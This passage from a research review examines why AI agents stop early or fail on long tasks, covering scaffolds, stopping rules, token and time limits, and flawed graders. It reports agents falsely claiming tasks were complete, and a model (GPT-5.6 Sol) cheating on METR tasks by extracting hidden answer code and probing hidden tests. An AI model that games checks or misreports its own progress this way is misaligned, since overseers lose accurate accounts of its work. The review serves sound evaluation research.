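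Agents also claimed to have completed cases when they had not. Reviewers who did not know which model had produced a run or how the run had scored read the agents' final summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete. Of these, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed required outcomes. Clear claims were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain.

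Vasudevan and colleagues then tested two models, changing one condition at a time. The most informative test added a verified route to the opening prompt. The route lists a sufficient set of steps, the information each step depends on and any necessary waiting. The table shows the share of runs that reached every required outcome and the share that also followed all the rules on consent, evidence and prohibited actions (a strict pass).

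| Condition | Gemini 3.7 Flash: all outcomes | Gemini 3.7 Flash: strict pass | Muse Spark 1.2: all outcomes | Muse Spark 1.2: strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3% | 29.8% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| With a verified route | 97.2% | 91.5% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Less reasoning | 25.5% | 10.6% | 44.0% | 17.0% |
| No delays, deadlines or false leads | 30.5% | 22.0% | 54.6% | 32.6% |

The first column for each model is the better guide to early stopping, because an agent can finish all the work and still miss a strict pass by breaking a rule. When Gemini was given the route, its incomplete runs fell from 87 of 141 to 4. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that these two models struggle mainly with finding a route, not with carrying it out.

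### Whether stopping early means being stuck

All 87 of Gemini's incomplete runs in the standard condition ended before the action limit. Adding a route to the prompt, with the same model, tools and limit, almost eliminated this early stopping. For Gemini, at least, early stopping seems to have depended on the lack of a plan rather than on a fixed tendency to quit. The route also helped Muse Spark greatly, although that model had used all 150 actions in a third of its standard runs. The lack of a plan may therefore lead one model to stop early and another to run out of actions.

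The unfinished work also fits this interpretation. Across all 14 models, 834 incomplete runs ended before the action limit, and in 688 of them the agent still lacked at least one required fact, document or status update. The final reports suggest that many agents did not think they had finished. Even if all 233 false claims of completion came from the 744 early finishes, they would account for less than a third of them. The other reports mixed finished and open work or made no clear claim of completion, as one would expect from an agent that had run out of ideas.

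But a route shows an agent when the job is finished as well as what to do next, and the standard condition does not fully reveal when the job is finished. In the walker case, the agent must obtain a letter confirming that the old walker can't be repaired, but the brief never mentions a letter. An agent that stopped without it may have had good reason to think the work was complete. Some of the recorded early stops and false claims may be partly evaluation artefacts. Giving the agent only the list of required outcomes would help to separate the effect of knowing when to stop from the effect of knowing the steps.

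A route also shortens the job. The median verified route has 16 operations. One operation can take several actions, but an agent that follows the route doesn't need to search for contacts or pursue false leads. If Gemini had learned in training to wrap up after about 50 actions, many runs with a route might have ended before that habit could matter. Removing the delays, deadlines and false leads partly tests this explanation, because it should shorten the work without revealing the route. When they were removed, Gemini's share of complete runs fell from 38.3% to 30.5%. However, Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that some of these obstacles may have given agents useful information, and removing them saves much less work than supplying the whole route.

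It's also unclear whether the agents stopped because they couldn't find a route or gave up before they had searched enough. Every case was solvable with the information available to the agent, and Gemini had on average more than 100 actions left when it quit. An agent that had learned from short episodes to give up a search quickly would behave the same way, and supplying a route would hide this problem because the agent would no longer need to search. Persistence alone wouldn't have been enough, though. Inkling averaged 127 actions per case and reached all the required outcomes in only 7.8% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 71 and did so in 81.6%.

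## Experiments that change the scaffold

In the patient-advocate cases, the experimenters wrote the route that helped agents finish. A scaffold can give similar help by having the agent plan first, keeping a list of unfinished work, or preventing the run from ending. Researchers measure the benefit by running the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds.

If an agent builds 12 of 40 features in a simple scaffold and all 40 in another, the model was evidently able to build the other 28, but the result doesn't show why it needed the second scaffold. For example, if the second scaffold starts a fresh session for every feature, the improvement fits both context degradation and a learned habit of finishing quickly, as does any other improvement from a clean context.

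### Anthropic's two scaffolds

The scaffold that Anthropic described in November 2025 uses two kinds of session. In the first, an "initializer" agent turns a short request into a set of files. A talk summary from the developers' conference AI Engineer (2026) lists them: a feature list, a progress file, a code repository, a start-up script, and flags that record which features pass their tests. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the feature list for a copy of Anthropic's chat site held more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing.

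Every later session starts a coding agent with an empty context. The agent reads the progress file and the history of code changes, works on one feature, and leaves an update for the next session. Anthropic had seen agents try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Working on one feature at a time makes this less likely. A new agent can also use the list to check whether the application is finished.

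Anthropic's 2026 scaffold for building whole applications has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification that leaves most technical details open, because an early mistake could spread through everything built later. A generator then writes the code in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agree on what will count as done, which for a level editor came to 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator operates the running application in a browser, as a user would, and grades the work. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

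An Anthropic engineer compared this scaffold with a single agent on a request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its game characters didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's planner turned the request into 16 features, and the resulting program produced a playable game. The full scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. There was no single-agent run on the same budget, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the scaffold's structure from the benefit of more work.

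### Removing one component at a time

The engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically. Performance fell, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time.

Without the planner, the generator started building with no specification and produced an application with fewer features. This resembles premature completion, but a small application could still satisfy a one-sentence request. The planner makes the task larger and more explicit, so removing it changes the task as well as the support the agent gets.

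The sprints became unnecessary with Claude Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for more than two hours without them on a request for a music-production program. The engineer had already dropped context resets when moving to Opus 4.5. A newer model can remove the need for part of a scaffold, but this doesn't show why the older model needed it, because the newer model may have been trained on longer episodes as well as being more capable.

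The evaluator remained useful for work near the limit of what the model could do. In its first review of the music program, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The generator had a full specification that explicitly required some of the missing features. A written list of requirements was evidently not enough here to stop it from handing over unfinished work.

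These findings come from a few runs, and the engineer judged the quality of the results. The evaluator isn't an independent measure either. In early runs it identified real faults but approved the work anyway, so the engineer rewrote its instructions over several rounds until its grades seemed reasonable.

### Sending the agent back to work

Forced continuation is easier to test in isolation, because an experimenter can change what happens when the agent tries to stop and keep everything else the same. The simplest version is a script that keeps restarting the agent, which developers call the "Ralph Wiggum" method. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that giving the agent a fixed request for further work after each stop, along with summaries of earlier work, raised average results on long security tasks.

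*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules by starting runs from identical saved states. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, worked on 22 families of tasks in business web services. The experimenters saved each run soon after the agent's first change to the data, when each model still had 16 of the 22 tasks unfinished. They then sent up to two neutral messages asking the agent to finish the request and preserve completed work. Flash ended with 20 correct results out of 22, and Pro with all 22.

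The experimenters had cut those runs short, so the result mainly shows that the agents could resume interrupted work. Ning and colleagues also sent the messages to agents that had stopped on their own. Flash had already succeeded on 20 of the 22 tasks and Pro on all 22, and the messages changed neither number. Because there were only two failures to repair, the test provides little evidence about whether reminders can fix premature completion.

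A stricter rule did worse. A program generated by a language model checked the result and, if it rejected it, sent the agent back without explaining what was wrong. From the interrupted states, this rule delivered 17 correct results for Flash and 16 for Pro. Across both kinds of starting state, 13 of the 17 results it withheld were correct. A faulty check can therefore cause over-persistence. In one case, the program rejected a correct assignment of work to a team, and the agent responded by moving two items to the wrong team, which the program then accepted.

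*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a check that an agent's answer must pass before it can stop. Each part of the answer must cite a recorded tool result, and a program recalculates the answer from those records. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the agent has to continue. The tasks were small synthetic data problems, and each run began with either complete or incomplete evidence. The table compares this check with an existing controller that has lenient completion rules and with a language model that reads the whole record.

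| Rule for ending the run | Stopped too early (of 66 incomplete starts) | Continued needlessly (of 66 complete starts) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language-model critic | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The evidence check eliminated premature endings but added only five completions. If all 66 complete starts led to completed tasks under both the controller and the evidence check, as the zeros in the third column suggest, then 26 of the incomplete starts did too under the controller and 31 under the evidence check. Most of the agents that could no longer stop early still didn't finish. They had at most four decisions and three extra tool calls, so a larger budget might have helped.

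Liu's check also needs a trusted list of the answers the task requires. For the 40-feature application, somebody would first have to write a reliable test for every feature. Those tests would give the agent clearer requirements as well as a stricter stopping rule.

Sometimes a run ends early even though the agent never decided to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares two stopping rules on 336 runs. Under the first, the scaffold relied on a status marker in the model's text, and 114 runs ended correctly. In 62 others, the model wrote a message without the marker and the scaffold ended the session. In 8, the model marked an unfinished task as complete. Under the second rule, the scaffold itself determined when to stop, and 164 runs ended correctly. Counting every early ending under the first rule as premature completion would wrongly attribute 62 endings to the model that resulted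 from how the scaffold handled a missing marker.

### Comparisons that find little difference

METR usually measures time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, in its basic form, is a loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals, then the scaffold carries out the best one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these with the model developers' own coding scaffolds, which have much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

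Claude Opus 4.5 did not clearly do better in Claude Code than in ReAct, and GPT-5 did not clearly do better in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off within its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the estimated horizon barely changed.

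The comparison didn't include forced continuation, though its author thought prompts discouraging agents from giving up early might moderately improve the results. Claude Code and Codex usually have a person checking in, while METR's agents worked alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report offering to do more, although there was no user to accept. To-do lists also sometimes caused problems. In one run, Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

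*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
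|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

A grid like this makes it possible to separate the contributions of the model and the scaffold. In the method that *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out, a score has four parts besides the overall mean μ:

score = μ + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

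The model effect is a model's average score across scaffolds minus the overall mean, and the scaffold effect is a scaffold's average score across models minus the same mean. The interaction shows whether a scaffold suits one model better than another. The overall mean is 93.9, Inkling's effect is −5.4 and Pi's is −1.7, which add up to an expected score of 86.8 for Inkling in Pi. It scored 84.1, and the 2.7-point shortfall is the interaction plus any chance variation.

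Across all individual attempts, Dan and colleagues attribute 31.7% of the variance in success to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to the interaction. The rest is variation between runs. The scaffold's share is small partly because these models solve most of the tasks in any scaffold. Scaffolds affected token use more, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

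The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Dan and colleagues conclude that failing agents did not give up. A general habit of quitting quickly is therefore unlikely to explain these failures, although a long run can still end with a false completion claim.

### Comparisons that find large differences

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on general-assistant questions in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold reached 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7. Before testing, he had registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support it.

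The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault at the provider. With those runs counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so a gap involving ReAct may partly reflect the tools. Even if the three scaffolds were equally good, noise would almost always produce some gap between the best and worst scores.

Other large estimates also have limits. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's success rate on a customer-service benchmark by 26.7 percentage points, but this was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, each attempted once. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of 11 to 15 points between scaffolds on a coding benchmark. On another, six leading models in one fixed scaffold differed by only 4.9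 points. This comparison makes the model's contribution look small because leading models are similar in ability by selection, and including a much weaker model would widen the range.

Pooling existing leaderboards doesn't settle the question. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), most scaffolds in its data appear in only one benchmark, so a scaffold's effect is hard to separate from the benchmark's.

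The small and large estimates are compatible if scaffolds matter mainly when a model is near its limit on a task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little to gain on coding tasks they nearly always solved, while Inkling was less reliable and more sensitive to the scaffold. METR's result fits this explanation less well, because its tasks include many that the models failed. But METR had already used even the simple scaffolds successfully, and none of the four scaffolds added an independent check on whether the work was finished.

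### Models trained inside a scaffold

Training can also cause a model to perform differently across scaffolds. Developers often run reinforcement learning inside the scaffold they plan to sell. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says its models train in the same scaffold customers use, so any change to the scaffold applies to both. A model trained this way may learn habits that work only with that scaffold's tools, reminders and stopping rules. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for training in many small scaffolds.

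In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions each of the system prompt, tools, feedback, context management and workflow, which gave 243 possible scaffolds. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single scaffold and another in 18, using the same tasks and number of training steps. The table shows success rates on a set of general office and file tasks.

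| Scaffold used in the test | Trained in one scaffold | Trained in 18 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| The single training scaffold | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 new combinations | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The two copies did equally well in the original scaffold. In the new combinations, the first copy lost 11.7 points and the second lost only 1.0. Since the copies started as the same model, their different sensitivity to the scaffold must come from training. Someone who tested only the first copy might conclude that the new scaffolds were worse.

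Training in 18 scaffolds helped less in Claude Code, where the second copy still scored 10 points below its result in the original scaffold. Claude Code wasn't especially hard for the untrained model, which scored 37.6% there and 34.8% in the new combinations. The remaining loss may therefore come from how much Claude Code differs from all 18 training scaffolds.

Most of what a model learns in one scaffold seems to carry over to others. Even the copy trained in a single scaffold beat the untrained model by 8.5 points in Claude Code. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points in two unseen scaffolds after training in one, compared with 9.5 and 20.3 after training in all three. *Harness-S* (2026) also finds that gains transfer, but scores remain lower in two outside scaffolds than in the training scaffold. On a set of harder professional tasks, however, single-scaffold training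 lowered the score of Bai and colleagues' smaller model from 6.8% to 5.8% in Claude Code, a drop too small to be strong evidence of harm. The same training raised the model's score from 7.2% to 10.2% in the new combinations.

A scaffold tuned for one model can also help another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to develop a scaffold automatically, then tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.0% with a simple command-line scaffold to 73.8% with the new one.

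METR's results suggest that co-training may matter less for leading models, since neither Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 clearly benefited from its developer's scaffold. But METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that it thought might be much better at using Codex.

Co-training a model with its scaffold could also produce early stopping, even when training episodes are long. Suppose a developer trains a model in a scaffold that answers every closing message with a request to check the work and continue. The agent loses nothing by writing that message too soon, because it always gets another turn. In a simple scaffold, the same message ends the run. An experimenter who added forced continuation would then see a large improvement and might attribute the early stopping to the simple scaffold or a short training horizon, when it happened because the model had learned to rely on a reminder that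 the simple scaffold doesn't provide.

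## How benchmark runs end, and what the evaluation itself causes

Besides choosing the scaffold, the people who build a benchmark set the time limit, decide what to tell the agent and write the grader. Each of these choices affects how many runs count as failures and how many of those failures look like early stopping.

### How often agents stop by choice

The 46 command-line tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench include repairing a program that analyses climate data, advising on a company buyout and playing chess. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on them. They divided every task into subtasks, scored each subtask from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. A run passed if its average was at least 0.95, and only 50 of the 782 runs passed.

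The 90-minute limit ended 518 of the 660 unsuccessful runs in the breakdown (79%), and the agent ended 124 (19%). Faults in the scaffold or the services around it ended the other 18. The breakdown seems to omit two of the 17 models. All 17 together would have 732 unsuccessful runs, and excluding xAI's Grok 4.5, which did best, and one of the two OpenAI models that tied for second gives exactly 660.

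Agents therefore ran out of time about four times as often as they stopped by choice. About 18% of all runs by the remaining 15 models still ended voluntarily, but not all of these stops were premature. In the chess task, for example, the agent plays an engine far stronger than any human and earns credit for how long it survives. An agent that stops after being checkmated has nothing left to do, but its run would apparently count as a voluntary exit with a low score.

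Most agents that stopped still had a lot of credit to earn. Their average score when they stopped ranged from 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.51 for its successor, Kimi K2.7 Code. Only 14 of the 124 runs had reached 0.75 or more. Li and colleagues call these 14 "false finishes" and conclude that agents overestimate how much they have completed.

Half of the 14 come from one legal task, in which seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. The agent in this task submits answers over 70 stages, so some of those runs may have reached the last stage with a few answers wrong, which would mean the agent finished the work but failed to check it.

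A time limit also hides premature completions that would have come later. Under a 90-minute limit, an agent that would have quit after two hours counts as a timeout, so the 19% depends heavily on the limit. In BABA-Bench, which limited actions instead of minutes, early finishes made up 71% of the incomplete runs.

### What a timeout can mean

An agent that times out may be slow, unable to do the task in any amount of time, or making good progress under too tight a limit. The record of the run shows that the agent was still working when time ran out, but not which of these was the case.

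GLM 5.1 averaged about 46 seconds per turn, which allowed fewer than 120 turns in 90 minutes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged about 16 seconds, which allowed almost 350. The length of a turn depends on the model's reasoning, the provider's servers and the commands the agent runs, so scores under a time limit partly reflect how fast the provider serves the model.

The scores suggest that most of the timed-out runs would have failed even with a little more time. They averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. At a steady pace, an agent that earned 0.35 in 90 minutes would need more than four hours in total to finish. Tencent's Hy3 somehow averaged 176 minutes per task despite the limit and passed only one task.

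Li and colleagues conclude that agents can take many correct actions but cannot manage their time over a long task. But the way they built the benchmark also made timeouts likely. They repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute limit and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging but still solvable in principle. A different limit would have produced different tasks, so the high share of timeouts is weak evidence of how often agents run out of time elsewhere.

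### Stopping early and never finishing

Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, set no limit on the number of turns. The agent starts with an empty folder and a long description of a Python library, and it has to write the whole library. The score is the share of the original library's tests that the agent's version passes. Three of the models show how differently runs can end:

| Model | Ended the run in under 100 turns | Never ended the run | Average turns | Average share of tests passed |
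|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

Ding and colleagues define early termination as calling the "finish" tool in fewer than 100 turns. This measures only run length, so it can misclassify runs. An agent that correctly wrote one of the smallest libraries, with about 300 lines of code, in 80 turns would count as stopping early, while an agent that left out half of a large library and finished at turn 150 would not.

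Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much the definition matters. Its early-termination rate is zero because it never finished in under 100 turns. But it chose to end 102 of its 104 runs, and only five of its libraries passed every test, so it ended at least 97 runs with some tests still failing. Many of those failures may come from bugs or misread requirements in code it did write. Its true rate of premature completion could be anywhere from zero to more than nine in ten.

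GPT-5's runs mostly ended differently. Ding and colleagues found that it often set up part of the library, asked whether to continue, and waited for an answer that never came. They attribute this to training for work with a person. They count such a run as "non-finish", a category that also includes system timeouts. In ordinary use, the user would have told it to continue. Repeating the runs with an instruction that nobody will reply, or with a single automatic reply, would show how many of them stopped only because of the question.

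Qwen3-Thinking's early stops look more like overconfidence. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model concludes from its own reasoning that its code works, and then skips the tests. Qwen3-Instruct, which is the same size but does not reason at length before acting, averaged 213 turns, three times as many as Qwen3-Thinking. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap, but the comparison does not show that the length of the training episodes was responsible.

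### Requirements the agent cannot see

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the visible checks cover file formats and a few simple examples, and they carry little weight. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images. An agent whose program passes every visible check may have good reason to treat the task as finished. But a careful engineer would anticipate some of these problems, so the hidden tests measure a real skill.

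Ding and colleagues measured the effect of hiding the tests by showing them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average share of tests passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Some of the original failures may have come from details the agent missed in the description or had no way to infer. But visible tests also help an agent find its own bugs and decide when to stop, so revealing the hidden requirements may not account for the whole 19-point gain.

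### Tests that reject correct work

Some graders reject work that does everything the task asked. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that the agent doesn't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

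In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what was described. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

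The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, but the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for much of what remained unsolved. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found evidence that the model had seen some of the answers in training.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only tasks flagged by an initial filter, so they would have missed any broken tasks that it didn't flag.

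Some of these flaws make agents look better than they are. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass and premature completion would be counted as success.

Each of these tasks requires one change to existing code, and neither audit tallied how the failed runs ended. The audits are good evidence that graders make mistakes but weak evidence about long projects.

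### Pass or fail

Under pass-or-fail grading, faulty tests matter more as the task grows. Suppose each of the 40 features in the web application has its own test, and each test has a 2% chance of rejecting correct work. If an application has to pass every test, 55% of correct applications will fail. If each feature earned separate credit, the same faults would lower the score by only 2% on average.

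Pass-or-fail grading also hides how far an agent got. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 90 runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, almost twice as many as passed. Without partial credit, a run that met nearly every requirement would look the same as one that achieved nothing, and the results wouldn't show that Kimi K2.6 tended to stop with far more left to do than Kimi K2.7 Code.

Even when evaluators agree on a pass mark, they still have to decide which successes are legitimate. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. On METR's simple ReAct scaffold, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used an intermediate submission to learn about the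 hidden tests.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is one reason the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three a robust measure of what the model can do.

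METR's standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. But the model might have succeeded if it had tried to do the task properly. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may depend on the instructions.

### What happens when the limit goes up

The most direct way to find out whether a limit caused a failure is to raise that limit and change nothing else. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They ran six models on the same scaffold and set token limits well above the usual ones. When the context filled up, the scaffold summarised the earlier turns.

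After each answer, the agent received only a message that its answer had been saved and an invitation to improve it or try something different. In a second version, the agent also learned whether the answer was correct, but the table shows results without this feedback. The two gains overlap, because later answers also use the extra tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from raising the limit (points) | Gain from answers after the first (points) |
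|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 9.3 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the usual limits were already generous, and raising them barely improved results. Asking the agent to continue after its first answer helped much more. The same model then found correct solutions, which suggests that many first answers came too soon.

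The reported gains from continuing are somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in the run was correct, even if an agent without feedback later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents tended to keep correct solutions. On that benchmark, at least, the benefit doesn't depend on someone picking out the best attempt, though it could still come from trying a second approach instead of completing the first.

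Token limits affect scores more when they are low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two coding benchmarks by about 25%. Published limits for TerminalBench start at the equivalent of about 930,000 tokens, so two evaluations with limits in the usual range can produce quite different scores for the same model.

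Low token limits also affect long tasks most. AISI compared how long 289 software and cybersecurity tasks take a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. With a fixed limit, an agent will therefore get a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones, and its success rate will fall with task length even if it could have solved them all with a higher limit.

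The token limit can change an estimate a great deal. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the task length with an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has still used the low limit on purpose, because without it the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons.

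When raising the token limit turns failures into successes, the old limit was part of the cause, although a more efficient agent might have succeeded within it. Often the extra budget doesn't help. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn a language model's abilities into a cheap program that could do the same job, and 21 of the 60 runs ended because they ran out of budget. Some agents did much better in replacement runs without that cut-off, but the total number of programs that fell short of the original model only dropped from 48 to 47. The budget therefore doesn't explain why the program was inadequate in most of the runs it cut off.

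### When the budget goes unused

An agent may also stop at about the same point when its limit is raised. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. The agent averaged 13.8 searches per question when allowed 30 searches and 30 page visits, and 14.2 when allowed 100 of each. It also had room left in its context window. Liu and colleagues report that it stopped because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck.

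Neither the limit nor a lack of space in the context window caused these stops. The agent could have learned from short training episodes to finish quickly, run out of ideas, or been wrongly convinced by its first plausible answer.

When an agent stops before using its full turn budget, a plateau in its scores can easily be mistaken for a limit on its ability. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on their library-writing tasks rose as they raised the turn limit from 50 to 200, then barely changed at higher limits. They concluded that reasoning and planning were the main obstacles. But with no limit, the model ended its runs after 182 turns on average, so a limit above 200 would rarely have affected it. Its scores would have levelled off even if another hundred turns of work would have helped. Testing whether more work helps would require both raising the limit and keeping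 the agent working.

Liu and colleagues tried this with their search agent. Whenever it proposed an answer, they sent it a message saying that it still had budget left and should look at more sources. Accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. The agent had therefore sometimes stopped too early, but continuing to search was not enough to answer most of the questions.

### Telling agents what they have left

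Agents may stop too soon because they don't know how much budget remains. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a note after every tool result that listed the calls used and the calls left. With a budget of 100 calls, this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. The improvement can't be credited to the numbers alone, because the note also told the agent to make the best use of its resources and the opening prompt included advice on how to search at different budget levels.

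A more elaborate version had the agent plan around its budget and check each proposed answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp was 18.7% when the run ended at the first answer that passed the check, and 24.6% when the agent used the remaining budget for new attempts. The higher figure partly reflects having several answers to choose from, but it shows that the agent could have used the leftover budget to improve its accuracy.

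Other models make poor use of the same information. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a running count of the remaining context made one model's runs much longer and another's shorter and less successful. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that models told the cost of each tool call and their remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability separately. At each step, an agent had to estimate the smallest and largest budget it would still need and warn if it was unlikely to finish. Across five leading models and four environments, skill at the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at making these estimates.

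Lin and colleagues also found that stopping hopeless runs early would save 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs use. Giving up is sometimes the right decision, and a developer who trains an agent only to persist would pay for many more runs that never succeed. Developers can train this decision directly, since imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning made agents better at stopping hopeless runs and giving warnings.

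## Failure causes assigned by reading transcripts

A transcript, the record of a run, shows whether the agent or a limit ended the run. Many researchers also use transcripts to judge why a run failed. A person or a language model reads the transcript, picks one or more causes from a list, and often names the step where the run went wrong. This method requires no new training or runs.

In an early example from its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR labelled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It attributed 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's to abandoning the task prematurely, and 12 of GPT-4's and 2 of o1's to repeating an unsuccessful action. The counts don't show why these proportions changed. o1 could solve more of the easy tasks, so its failures probably came from harder ones, which give any agent more reason to quit.

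### Labels on tasks of controlled length

Wang, Bai and colleagues built a set of tasks called HORIZON to see how the causes of failure change as tasks get longer. They lengthened some tasks by inserting steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, such as one or two extra permission checks per level in an operating system. They lengthened others by joining several independent tasks into one. As tasks got longer, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came earliest on website tasks.

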